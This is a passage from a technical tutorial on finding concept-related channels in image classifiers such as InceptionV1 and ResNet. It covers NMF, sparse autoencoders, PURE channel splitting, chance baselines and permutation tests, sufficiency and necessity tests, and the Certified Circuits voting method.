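where $M$ is a measure of performance, $E$ is the set of all connections, $E_C$ is the circuit and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. They add that $M$ should differ from the quantity used to choose the connections. Hamblin and colleagues do run the circuit on its own, although they judge it by one channel's responses instead of the network's answers. The deletion tests for the other two methods show that a circuit contains something the network needs, but not that it contains everything. Removing only the wheel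 detectors might also prevent a network from recognizing cars.

Cross-Layer Attribution is more useful for studying a concept when nobody knows which channels represent it. Granular Concept Circuits suit questions about a single puzzling image. The choice of images affects the results of all three methods. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit unpredictably.

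Cross-Layer Attribution and Granular Concept Circuits also treat each channel as a unit, which can hide part of what the channel does. Rajaram and colleagues describe the additional channels they found in all three layers of the car circuit as selective for cars. Olah and colleagues had reported that after mixed4c, the network spreads its car detector's output over channels in the next layer that mainly detect other things, especially dogs. Both descriptions could be right, because Cross-Layer Attribution selected the channels using 100 photographs of cars, which would not show whether the same channels also respond to dogs.

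## Regrouping channels when single ones mislead

Some of InceptionV1's dog channels also carry the output of its car detector, which illustrates two problems with scoring channels one at a time. One channel can stand for several things, and evidence for one thing can be spread over many channels. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) describes both as obstacles to explaining a network neuron by neuron.

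### How the two problems distort a ranking

A polysemantic channel gets one score for everything it does. Suppose one channel responds with 10 to dogs and 6 to cars, and another responds with 5 to cars and 0 to everything else. Ranking by mean activation on photographs of cars puts the dog-and-car channel first. But its top-activating images all show dogs, so a person who inspects them might think the network classifies cars by detecting dogs. Ablation has a similar problem, because ranking channels by the drop in overall accuracy adds up a channel's unrelated contributions to recognizing dogs and cars.

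A feature that is spread over many channels tends to rank too low. Suppose a feature is present in half of the images and raises each of 100 channels by 1, while everything else in the images makes each channel fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 2. Each channel's correlation with the feature is then only 0.24, while the correlation for the sum of the 100 channels is 0.93. A ranking of single channels would miss the feature, although later layers could easily detect it by adding the channels.

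The usual explanation for polysemantic channels is the *superposition hypothesis*, which holds that a network represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature its own combination of channels. Cats and cars rarely appear in the same place, so a network can use one channel for both and distinguish them using other channels. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites theoretical work suggesting that networks tend to represent their less important features this way. It also cites evidence that polysemantic channels can arise incidentally, from noise or from penalties used in training, so finding one doesn't prove that the network had run out of channels.

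### Factorizing the activation tensor

If features correspond to combinations of channels, one can search for the combinations and rank those instead. *Non-negative matrix factorization*, or NMF, does this with a small number of groups. It starts by flattening the activation tensor into a matrix $V$ with a row for every position in every image and a column for every channel. For 100 images and a layer with 512 channels and 14×14 positions, $V$ has 100 × 196 = 19,600 rows and 512 columns. NMF approximates it by the product of two smaller matrices:

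$$\min_{S\ge 0,\;G\ge 0}\;\lVert V-SG\rVert_F^2$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. With ten groups, $G$ is a 10×512 matrix whose rows give each channel's weight in each group, and $S$ is a 19,600×10 matrix that gives each group's strength at each position. Each column of $S$ can be reshaped into 100 maps of 14×14, so a group has an activation map for every image, just like a channel. A person then has ten groups to inspect instead of 512 channels.

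A small example with four positions and three channels shows how this separates the uses of a polysemantic channel:

| Position | Channel P | Channel Q | Channel R | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Group 1 has weights of 1, 1 and 0 for the three channels, and group 2 has weights of 0, 1 and 3. At position 4, group 1 has a strength of 2 and group 2 has a strength of 1, which gives 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 3, 3), exactly the recorded activations. Channel Q belongs to both groups, so its own map mixes two patterns that the group maps separate.

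Requiring non-negative values prevents one group from cancelling another. PCA would reconstruct the matrix at least as accurately with the same number of groups, but it allows negative weights and forces the groups to be perpendicular, so a position with a dog might come out as "animal in a landscape" minus "landscape". Non-negativity suits layers that set negative results to zero. For other layers, a variant called semi-NMF allows negative values in one of the two matrices. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to language models in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*.

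No practical algorithm is guaranteed to find the best factorization. The standard approach holds $G$ fixed and finds the best $S$, then holds $S$ fixed and finds the best $G$, and repeats. Each step is easy to solve, but the result is only a local optimum and can depend on the starting values. The scale of a group is also arbitrary, because doubling its weights and halving its strengths leaves the product unchanged. Ranking groups by average strength is therefore meaningful only after rescaling every group's weights to the same length.

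### Groups for an image, a game and a class

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an article in Distill by Olah and six co-authors, used NMF to summarize what InceptionV1 detects in a single photograph, so the matrix has only one row for each position in the layer. The authors reported from experience, not measurement, that non-negative groups seemed more independent and more meaningful than groups made without the constraint. Their code makes six groups by default. Each image needs its own factorization, so group 3 in one image has no connection with group 3 in another.

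The article also points out that one can factorize attributions instead of activations. An attribution estimates how much an activation contributed to the output, so the resulting groups best describe why the network produced its answer, rather than what it detected, which groups from activations describe best.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, tried both on a small convolutional network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. They sampled a few thousand screens from the game and factorized them together, so the same groups applied to every screen. In a layer with 32 channels, they made 16 groups and labelled them by hand. These included groups for coins, walls and the ends of platforms, but some labels were still mixed, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". The group for coins also responded to a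 white square in the top left corner, where the game displays the player's speed. NMF treats every position alike, so it can't separate two uses of a channel that differ only in where they occur.

Factorizing attributions worked better when the team wanted only four groups. They used integrated gradients to attribute the network's estimate of its chance of success, and stored positive and negative attributions in separate rows because NMF doesn't work with negative numbers. The four groups responded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the player or enemies moving right. With either kind of input, most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel. So in this network NMF mainly selected the relevant channels, and was probably only slightly better than a plain ranking.

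To check the groups, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights to block input from the buzzsaw group. The edited network failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, while other kinds of failure hardly changed. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible, the unedited network failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one. The group matters a lot, but the network must also detect buzzsaws in ways that the factorization did not put in that group.

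*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used NMF to explain whole classes. They collected the images that a ResNet-50 assigned to a class, including its mistakes, because leaving those out could hide its biases. They cut each image into crops, ran the crops through the network and averaged each channel over positions, which gave one row per crop instead of one per position. In all their experiments they made 25 groups, which they call concepts. For "chain saw", the most important concepts corresponded to the engine, the blade, heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

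If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorizes their activations in an earlier layer into sub-concepts. The researchers tested these by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops, which guessing would get right 20% of the time. Non-experts were right 61% of the time with the original concepts and 67% with the sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, a difference small enough to be chance.

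To rank the concepts, CRAFT multiplies their strengths by random numbers between 0 and 1, reconstructs the activations and runs the rest of the network. The score is the *total Sobol index*:

$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

Here $Y$ is the class score and $M_{\sim i}$ is the set of random numbers for all concepts except $i$. The index is the share of the variation in the score that remains, on average, when only concept $i$ varies. It handles duplicates better than single removals do. In the earlier dog example, where the score was $\min(1,\,a+b)+0.2\,c$, the two interchangeable snout detectors get 0.57 each and the fur detector gets 0.06. The values can add up to more than 1 because the index counts each interaction once for every concept involved.

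Fel and Picard's team also tested whether the explanations help people predict the network's answers. On photographs of huskies and wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations predicted about 94% of the answers correctly, compared with 82% for those who had seen Grad-CAM heat maps and 62% for those who had seen no explanations. For two species of fox, CRAFT's explanations did not help, and people who saw them were right about 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw none.

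None of the three projects used a rule to choose its number of groups. With too few groups, NMF merges unrelated features, and with too many it splits one feature into several near-copies. A reasonable check is to repeat the factorization with different numbers of groups and different starting values, and trust the groups that keep appearing. The CRAFT researchers report little variation between runs in their tests of how the concepts affect the output, but acknowledge that the solution isn't guaranteed to be unique.

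### Sparse autoencoders

NMF with ten or 25 groups summarizes a few images or one class. A layer that represents thousands of features needs a much longer list, usually called a *dictionary*, and researchers now mostly build one with a *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE. This is a small network trained on the activations of the network under study. It takes the list $a$ of all channels' activations at one position and computes a strength for each feature:

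$$z=\max\bigl(0,\;W_e(a-b)+b_e\bigr)$$

It then tries to reconstruct the activations from the strengths:

$$\hat a=b+\sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, which is a list of channel weights like a row of $G$ in NMF, and training adjusts $W_e$, $b_e$, $b$ and the directions. There are usually several times as many features as channels. To keep most features at zero for any one position, training minimizes

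$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly to penalize active features. Suppose that two channels both respond with 3. A dictionary with one feature per channel needs two strengths of 3, which add up to 6. A feature that points along the diagonal, with weights of 0.71 for both channels, needs only one strength of 4.24. If the two channels often respond together, the penalty therefore favours a single feature for the combination. The directions must have a fixed length, or else training could avoid the penalty by making them longer and the strengths smaller.

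The penalty also makes the strengths too low. If one feature can reconstruct an activation perfectly with strength $s$, the loss is smallest at $s-\lambda/2$. A *TopK* autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest strengths.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, treat these methods as one problem with different constraints:

| Method | Constraint |
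|---|---|
| k-means clustering | Each row belongs to exactly one group |
| PCA | Groups are perpendicular to one another |
| NMF | All weights and strengths are zero or positive |
| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes the strengths, and few are above zero |

In a comparison on four vision models, including the convolutional network ConvNeXt, sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations more accurately than variants of non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) with the same number of active features. The autoencoders also learn from small batches of data, so they can handle far more images than standard NMF, which works on the whole matrix at once.

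### The missing curve detectors of InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the five early layers that Olah's team had catalogued by hand. She sampled ten positions from each ImageNet training image, favoring those with large activations because most positions show background and produce small ones. To save computation, she used only one branch of each of the last two layers. The dictionaries had two to eight times as many features as there were channels.

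The catalogue of curve detectors had gaps because no channel responded to curves at certain orientations. Gorton measured how strongly each feature responded to artificial curves of varying orientation and radius, as in *Curve Detectors*. Some features closely matched the known channels, and others responded to curves at the missing orientations. The network had apparently been detecting those curves with combinations of channels, which nobody could have found by ranking or inspecting single channels.

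The autoencoders also split polysemantic channels. Channel 359 of mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, and its activations came mainly from three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, and the third responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected the third was a flaw of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a higher $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This fits her suspicion, but it also means that the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ partly determines which features appear.

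Gorton calls the work a very early report and presents examples rather than a systematic evaluation. She had assumed that each feature would lie within one branch of a layer, but when she trained an autoencoder on all of mixed3b, even the features most concentrated on the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of their positive weights there. Her original dictionaries therefore miss some features that are spread over several branches. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continued this work with autoencoders that limit the number of active features, and concludes that understanding the whole network will still require automated interpretation of the features.

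### How much the features change between runs

Everyone who studies the same network finds the same channels, but the features of a sparse autoencoder also depend on the random numbers its training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B, varying only these numbers. In dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% were shared between runs. Autoencoders trained with a sparsity penalty were more stable than the TopK kind. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations but not a complete list of the features the model really uses.

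Fel and Lubana's team found similar instability in vision models. They measure stability by pairing the $m$ features of two dictionaries as well as possible and averaging the similarity of the pairs:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl|\cos(d_i,\,d'_{\pi(i)})\bigr|$$

where $\pi$ assigns each feature $i$ of one dictionary a different partner $\pi(i)$ in the other. For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, a large vision transformer, the stability was around 0.5. The researchers read this, as a first approximation, as half of the concepts staying the same and half being new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature had a partner with a similarity of 0.5, which would mean that no concept stayed quite the same. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) therefore also counts how many features have a partner with a similarity above 0.7.

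NMF and similar methods were more stable than the autoencoders but reconstructed the activations less well. To get both advantages, Fel, Lubana and their co-workers proposed *archetypal* autoencoders, which require every feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations. This keeps the directions from drifting into regions without data. A version that allows small deviations from this rule reconstructed activations as well as ordinary autoencoders did and was about as stable as the older methods.

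Two features with similar directions can still respond to different parts of an image, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing them. Li removed a feature from a vision transformer, separately removed its partner from another run's dictionary, and measured how much the output changed each time. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, between 12% and 70% of the pairs passed, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners at random.

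Running the rest of the network for every pair is slow, so Li also derived a check that uses only the layer itself. It computes

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the similarity of the directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the strengths across positions, and $r$ is the ratio of the overall size of the strengths. Two identical features score 0, and a pair passes at 0.25 or below. If the directions are almost the same, with $c=0.95$, and the strengths are equally large, a strength similarity of 0.8 gives 0.48, so the pair fails. In the main comparison, this check predicted the result of the full test wrongly for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting.

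Li trained each autoencoder on only 4,000 images, and more data might give more stable features. The models were transformers, so these percentages don't carry over directly to convolutional networks. But there is no obvious reason why convolutional networks would avoid the instability. A researcher who finds an interesting feature in one should train a second autoencoder to see whether the feature reappears.

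Unstable features may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one would reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones had little effect individually. Groups of unstable features still spanned similar subspaces in different runs, which suggests that the autoencoders divided the same underlying structure in different ways. If this also holds for image classifiers, removing unstable features from a dictionary would shorten it with little loss, although it could remove features that matter only as a group.

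### Ranking thousands of features

Sparse autoencoders seem to bring back the problem they were supposed to solve, because they produce too many features to inspect by hand. The last layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, and a dictionary eight times as large has 16,384 features. Inspecting them at five minutes each would take one person 1,365 hours, more than half the time needed to inspect every channel in the network.

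However, a person needs to inspect only the top 20 or 50 features in the dictionary. Every feature has an activation map, so the rankings for channels also work for features. One can count how often a feature is among the strongest for a class, compare that with how often it is among the strongest for images in general, or estimate its effect on the class score with a gradient or an ablation. The gradient estimate multiplies the feature's strength by the sum, over all channels, of the feature's weight on each channel times that channel's gradient. Scoring eight times as many units takes more computing time but hardly any more of a person's time. Each of the top features is also more likely than a top channel to have a single meaning.

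Testing more features produces more false discoveries. If 16,384 irrelevant features each had a 5% chance of looking relevant by accident, about 819 would pass. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses this with *model-X knockoffs*, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries among the selected items. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, with similar statistics but no information of its own about the outcome. It then keeps only the features that score clearly higher than their copies.

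The selected features may still be hard to interpret. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that top-activating images work well only for features that respond to a particular part of an image, and may fail for those that depend on the whole image. Large dictionaries can also contain overly specific features. If an autoencoder splits "dog" into 50 features for breeds and poses, the importance of dogs is spread over 50 places in the ranking, much as it was with channels. Grouping features that respond to the same patches, as NeuroCartography does with channels, would reduce this problem.

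A ranking of features also leaves out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Li's autoencoders left about 10% of the variation in the activations unexplained in two of the settings. The network could be using evidence in that remainder, and no feature's score would reflect it.

### Splitting one channel by its inputs

Researchers who already have a short list of channels can split the polysemantic ones on it without building a dictionary for the whole layer. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that a channel with two meanings receives them through two different sets of channels in the layer below. Hamblin and colleagues found this for the channel that responds to terriers and metal cylinders. PURE looks for such sets with a simpler calculation:

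1. Find the 100 images that activate channel $k$ most strongly.
2. For each image, compute how much each channel $i$ in the layer below contributed to the response, using its activation times the gradient: $R_i=A_i\,\partial A_k/\partial A_i$.
3. Use k-means clustering to sort the 100 lists of contributions into two clusters. Each cluster defines a *virtual channel*.
4. For a new image, compute the same list and assign the response to the cluster with the nearest centre.

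Suppose a fur channel and a straight-line channel contribute (5, 0), (4, 1), (0, 6) and (1, 5) on four top images. The first two images, where the fur channel contributes more, form one cluster, and the other two form another. In one of the researchers' examples, a channel responded to both hairy dogs and mazes.

PURE was applied to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. Polysemantic channels were identified by cropping each image to the part that caused the response, computing CLIP embeddings of the crops and checking whether these formed two well-separated clusters. In ResNet-50, splitting the crops into two clusters produced a large improvement for a few hundred of the 2,048 channels. One of these channels responded to both printed letters and orcas, and another to both dog faces and horizontal lines of text. The improvement was smaller for the other channels, so by this measure most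 are not strongly polysemantic.

An earlier method clusters the images by the activations of the whole layer instead. PURE's clusters agreed better with CLIP's measure of which crops look alike. Activations reflect everything in the image, whereas the contributions reflect only what made the chosen channel respond. For example, one channel responds to vegetation on the horizon. A boat or an airplane in the same photograph changes the layer's activations but has little to do with why this channel responded.

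CLIP is an imperfect measure of these clusters. One channel seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs, although the channel may be detecting the same thing in both. Dreyer, Purelku and their co-workers ask whether the goal should be to separate things that look different to people or things that the network processes differently. The second goal is more useful for explaining the network, but similarity between crops can't show whether a method has reached it.

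The user also has to choose the number of clusters. If the user chooses two, k-means splits even a channel with one meaning, and two clusters are too few for the channels with three meanings that the researchers also found. So it makes sense to measure how well separated the clusters are before splitting a channel. PURE also uses only the 100 strongest responses, so it can miss a meaning that produces weaker ones, such as cars in the channel that responds with 10 to dogs and 6 to cars.

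PURE doesn't help with features that are spread over many channels. Each of those channels may respond most strongly to something else, so the feature might not appear in any channel's top 100 images. Finding it requires a method that analyzes many channels together, such as NMF or a sparse autoencoder.

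## Testing whether the selection holds up

Every method in the previous sections returns a result for any network and any set of images. A ranking always has a top 20, even if none of the channels matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this problem with a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran the standard analysis of the time. The analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, in an untrained language model with random weights, some components of the activations correlated with whether sentences from film reviews were positive.

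### New images and the chance baseline

Suppose that none of the 5,488 channels in InceptionV1's nine mixed layers had anything to do with a class score, and that they all varied independently. Over 100 images, each channel's correlation with the score would still fluctuate around zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The probability that every channel stays below some value $r$ is

$$\bigl(1-P(|r_k|>r)\bigr)^{5488}$$

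where $r_k$ is the correlation for one irrelevant channel. This probability is one half at $r=0.37$, so the highest absolute correlation would typically be about 0.37. The 20th-highest would be about 0.29. A correlation of 0.2, which would pass the usual 5% test of significance for one channel chosen in advance, would not stand out at all. With 1,000 images instead of 100, the highest correlation would typically be only 0.12.

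The simplest check is to recompute the scores on *held-out images*, which were not used in the search. If an irrelevant channel scored 0.37 the first time, its expected score on 100 new images is zero, and its actual score will be within 0.2 of zero 95% of the time. A relevant channel should keep most of its score. Some decline is normal, because the highest-ranked channels tend to have been lucky as well as relevant. The selection has failed if its channels score no better on the held-out images than channels picked at random.

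The test images must also have played no part in choosing the settings. If a researcher tries three layers and five list lengths and reports the best result, that result needs to be confirmed on images that weren't used in the comparison.

A *permutation test* estimates the chance level directly, without assuming that the channels are independent:

1. Keep the recorded activations as they are, but shuffle the class scores among the images.
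2. Compute every channel's correlation again and write down only the highest absolute value.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and compare the highest real correlation with the 1,000 shuffled ones.

If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. In the example with independent channels, the cut-off would be about 0.43. It would probably be lower in a real network, because many channels are near-copies, so 5,488 of them amount to fewer separate attempts. Shuffling accounts for this because it keeps each image's activations together.

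The same test works for any importance score computed from the class scores, including those with no simple formula for the chance level. For example, the highest PCACE value for "Egyptian cat" in VGG-16's first layer was just under 0.32, which is hard to judge without knowing what values shuffled class scores would produce.

A channel can pass both tests even if the network never learned anything about the class. In a network with random weights, some channels respond to colour, and photographs of fish contain more blue than most. The correlation between those channels and a "fish" label is real, so it survives both shuffling and new images. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the whole analysis on a second network with the same architecture and random weights. For probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, this comparison eliminated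 some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. If a channel-selection method gives a concept equally high scores in the untrained network, the scores are not evidence that training produced a detector.

### Comparing with other selections of the same size

Removing 20 channels usually does some damage, whichever 20 they are. To find out whether a selection is better than chance, one can run the same test on many random selections with the same number of channels in each layer. A single random selection is not enough, because removing it could do unusually little damage. With 99 random selections, the chosen one ranks in the top 5% if no more than four do better. The selection fails if its result falls in the middle of the random ones.

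Ranking channels by activation takes almost no computation and is harder to beat than random selection, as the CatFish experiment showed. If a complicated method does no better than the activation ranking, its channels may still matter, but the extra computation brought no benefit. Checking how much the two lists overlap also helps, because if they share 18 of their 20 channels, almost no experiment could distinguish them.

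### Keeping only the selection, then removing it

A selection is *sufficient* if the network still produces the behaviour with every other channel set to zero or an average value. It is *necessary* if setting the selected channels to such values makes the behaviour disappear. The earlier dog example shows why one test can't substitute for the other. Its two snout detectors, $a$ and $b$, and its fur detector, $c$, gave a score of $\min(1,\,a+b)+0.2\,c$. All three channels respond with 1, so the full score is 1.2.

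| Selection | Score with only the selection | Score without the selection |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $c$ | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| $a$ and $b$ | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| $a$, $b$ and $c$ | 1.2 | 0 |

The selection of $a$ and $c$ is perfectly sufficient, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2 because $b$ takes over. The selection of $b$ and $c$ does equally well, so sufficiency doesn't identify a single correct list. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination*, meaning that any of several mechanisms could produce the same behaviour alone. The paper considers this a deeper problem than chance correlations because more data doesn't solve it. Richer experiments, such as removing $a$ and $b$ together, can help.

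An insufficient selection is easy to recognize because the network stops classifying images correctly. A selection can also wrongly look sufficient. If, for example, the remaining channels make the network label every image "crocodile", its accuracy on photographs of crocodiles will be 100%. One therefore also has to run the reduced network on images of other classes and count how often it labels them "crocodile".

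Removing the selected channels to test whether a class depends on them can give two kinds of negative result. If nothing changes, the channels are either irrelevant or have substitutes elsewhere in the network. If accuracy falls on every class, the channels matter to the network as a whole but do not explain the class in question.

To show that the selected channels are sufficient for a prediction, one also has to switch off the others. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) look for the smallest part of an image that preserves a network's answer. When they kept about 5% of the pixels in a photograph of an Entlebucher, a breed of dog, ResNet-18's confidence in the answer rose from 0.26 to 0.53. They then select the channels in each layer that respond most strongly to the remaining pixels, and describe the resulting circuit as sufficient for the prediction. But every channel was still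 working when they tested the masked photograph, so the test shows only that those pixels are sufficient.

### Repeating the search with different examples

If a list of channels describes how the network detects crocodiles, another set of crocodile photographs should produce roughly the same list. To test this, one can split the concept dataset in half, run the search on each half and compute the intersection over union of the two lists. Two lists of 50 channels that share 40 have an intersection over union of 40/60, or about 0.67.

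This number also needs a chance baseline. If each list contains a fraction $s$ of a layer's channels, two random lists have an intersection over union of about

$$\frac{s}{2-s}$$

Two random lists of 50 out of 512 channels have an expected Jaccard overlap (the number of shared channels divided by the number that appear in either list) of about 0.05, so an overlap of 0.67 is a strong result. For lists that keep 70% of the layer, the expected overlap is 0.54, so 0.67 would be only slightly better than chance. The search fails this test if replacing a few photographs with equally good ones changes much of the list.

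### How Certified Circuits works

*Certified Circuits*, which Anani and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, makes this test part of the search. It can use any selection method that takes a set of images and returns a list of channels or connections:

1. Delete each image from the concept dataset with probability $p$, independently of the others.
2. Run the selection method on the remaining images. Every channel on the resulting list gets one vote.
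3. Repeat this many times. Anani and colleagues use 1,000 runs.
4. Include a channel if its share of the votes is reliably above a threshold $t$, and exclude it if the share is reliably below $1-t$. Otherwise, abstain. Only the included channels form the circuit.

With $t=0.95$, the method selects a channel with 990 of 1,000 votes, excludes one with 10, and abstains on one with 700. A channel needs roughly 980 votes to be selected, rather than just over 950, because the method corrects for random variation in the votes and for making thousands of decisions at once.

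The method also computes how many changes to the dataset the majority for each included or excluded channel can withstand. A change means adding, deleting or replacing one image. The largest guaranteed number, called the *radius*, is

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-t)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. To see where this comes from, suppose that someone replaces $r$ images. In a run that happens to delete all $r$ of them, the replacement makes no difference, and this happens with probability $p^r$. The channel's share of the votes can therefore change by at most $1-p^r$. A share above $t$ stays above one half as long as

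$$t-(1-p^r)\ge 0.5$$

which rearranges to the formula for the radius.

For $t=0.95$ and $p=0.9$, the fraction is $\log 0.55/\log 0.9$, or 5.67, so the radius is 5. Five replacements could lower a share of 0.95 by at most 0.41, to 0.54. Six could lower it to 0.48 and reverse the majority. The drawback is that each run uses only about a tenth of the images, so from a dataset of 50 photographs, the selection method gets five on average. Raising the threshold hardly helps, since even unanimous votes would increase the radius only to 6.

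The proof supports a narrower guarantee than Anani and colleagues' statement that the certified circuit provably remains unchanged within the radius. It shows only that most runs would still make the same decision about each included or excluded channel. If the share of runs selecting a channel fell from 0.95 to 0.54, most would still select it, but repeating the whole procedure would lead the method to abstain on that channel and leave it out. The proof also doesn't cover channels on which the method first abstained, and some of these could enter the new circuit.

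A thousand runs can be quick because many selection methods score each image separately and then average the scores. The network processes each image only once, and each run averages the scores from a different subset of images. For one class in ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50, 1,000 runs took 2.4 seconds in total, compared with one second for a single ordinary search.

### Results on ResNets and on transformers

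For the ResNet-101 experiments, Anani and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet classes at random and used 50 photographs of each. They ranked the 3,840 channels at the ends of the network's four stages by a gradient-based relevance score, separately within each stage, and kept the top fraction. They set $t=0.95$ and $p=0.6$, which gives a radius of 1 and leaves about 20 photographs for each run. To test a circuit, they set all other channels at these four points to zero and measured accuracy on images of the circuit's class.

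They also tested the circuits on image sets that differ from the ones used in the search. ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that standard classifiers get wrong. OOD-CV shows objects in unusual poses, weather and surroundings. The ImageNet-C images in this test are blurred. The table gives accuracy, with the share of channels in the circuit in parentheses.

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
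|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |

The certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than the ordinary circuits on every set. Part of the benefit comes from averaging over many runs, since a simpler version that included every channel with more than half of the votes also beat the ordinary circuits. The certified circuits beat this simpler version by a wide margin, so leaving out the channels with divided votes helped too.

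For "digital watch", the included channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels on which the method abstained responded to hands and wrists. This fits Anani and colleagues' explanation. Wrists appear in only some of the photographs, so whether a wrist channel is included depends on which photographs remain.

The gain depends heavily on how the underlying method scores channels. Ranking them by activation instead of relevance raised accuracy only from 80% to 82% on ImageNet and from 20% to 36% on ImageNet-A.

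It is strange that a circuit recognizes 94% of the images when the full network recognizes only 7% of them. Anani and colleagues suggest that larger circuits contain competing or spurious features, which reduce accuracy. That is plausible, but removing the evidence for all other classes could also make the circuit assign almost any image to its own class. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only images of the circuit's class.

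A fourth set, ImageNet-O, adds to this doubt. The certified circuits score 98% on it, but Anani and colleagues describe its objects as belonging to none of the network's classes. If so, the high score may mean that the circuits produce false positives. Running each circuit on images from the other 99 classes would show whether they do.

The figures are also optimistic because the ImageNet row uses the same 50 photographs as the search, and each figure is the best over all circuit sizes. Both choices apply to ordinary circuits too, so they don't by themselves explain the certified circuits' advantage.

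The method made much less difference in ViT-B/16, an image-classifying transformer, where the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points on every image set. In GPT-2 Small, a language model, both kinds of circuit solved three simple tasks perfectly, and the certified ones used between 38% and 75% fewer connections. When the researchers added distractions to the prompts of the hardest task, accuracy was 91% with the certified circuit and 85% with the ordinary one. The large gains in accuracy therefore appeared only in ResNets, and mainly with one way of scoring their channels.

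### What a stable selection can get wrong

A radius of 1 covers a change to only one photograph out of 50. Larger radii require more images. With 50 photographs per class, circuits with a radius of 11 or more performed noticeably worse, because each run used at most a few photographs. With 1,000 photographs, even circuits with a radius of 59 did better than ordinary ones on every image set.

Repeating the procedure on the same photographs with different random deletions gave nearly identical circuits, with an average intersection over union of 0.97. This shows that 1,000 runs are enough, but not that the photographs represent the class well. Searching again on the shifted image sets is a better test. Certified circuits from those searches generally resembled their originals more closely than ordinary circuits did, although results for ImageNet-O varied widely for both.

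The certificate shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct, however large the radius. A method that always returned the first 50 channels of a layer, regardless of the images, would get unanimous votes and a certificate. If channels are ranked by activation, the InceptionV1 channels that respond to the border of every image would pass too. Voting removes wrist channels because wrists appear in only some photographs of watches. But most ImageNet photographs of tench show a person holding the fish, so a channel for hands would probably appear on nearly every list and pass. The removal test is needed to check whether the network needs that channel.

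### Whether people understand the channels

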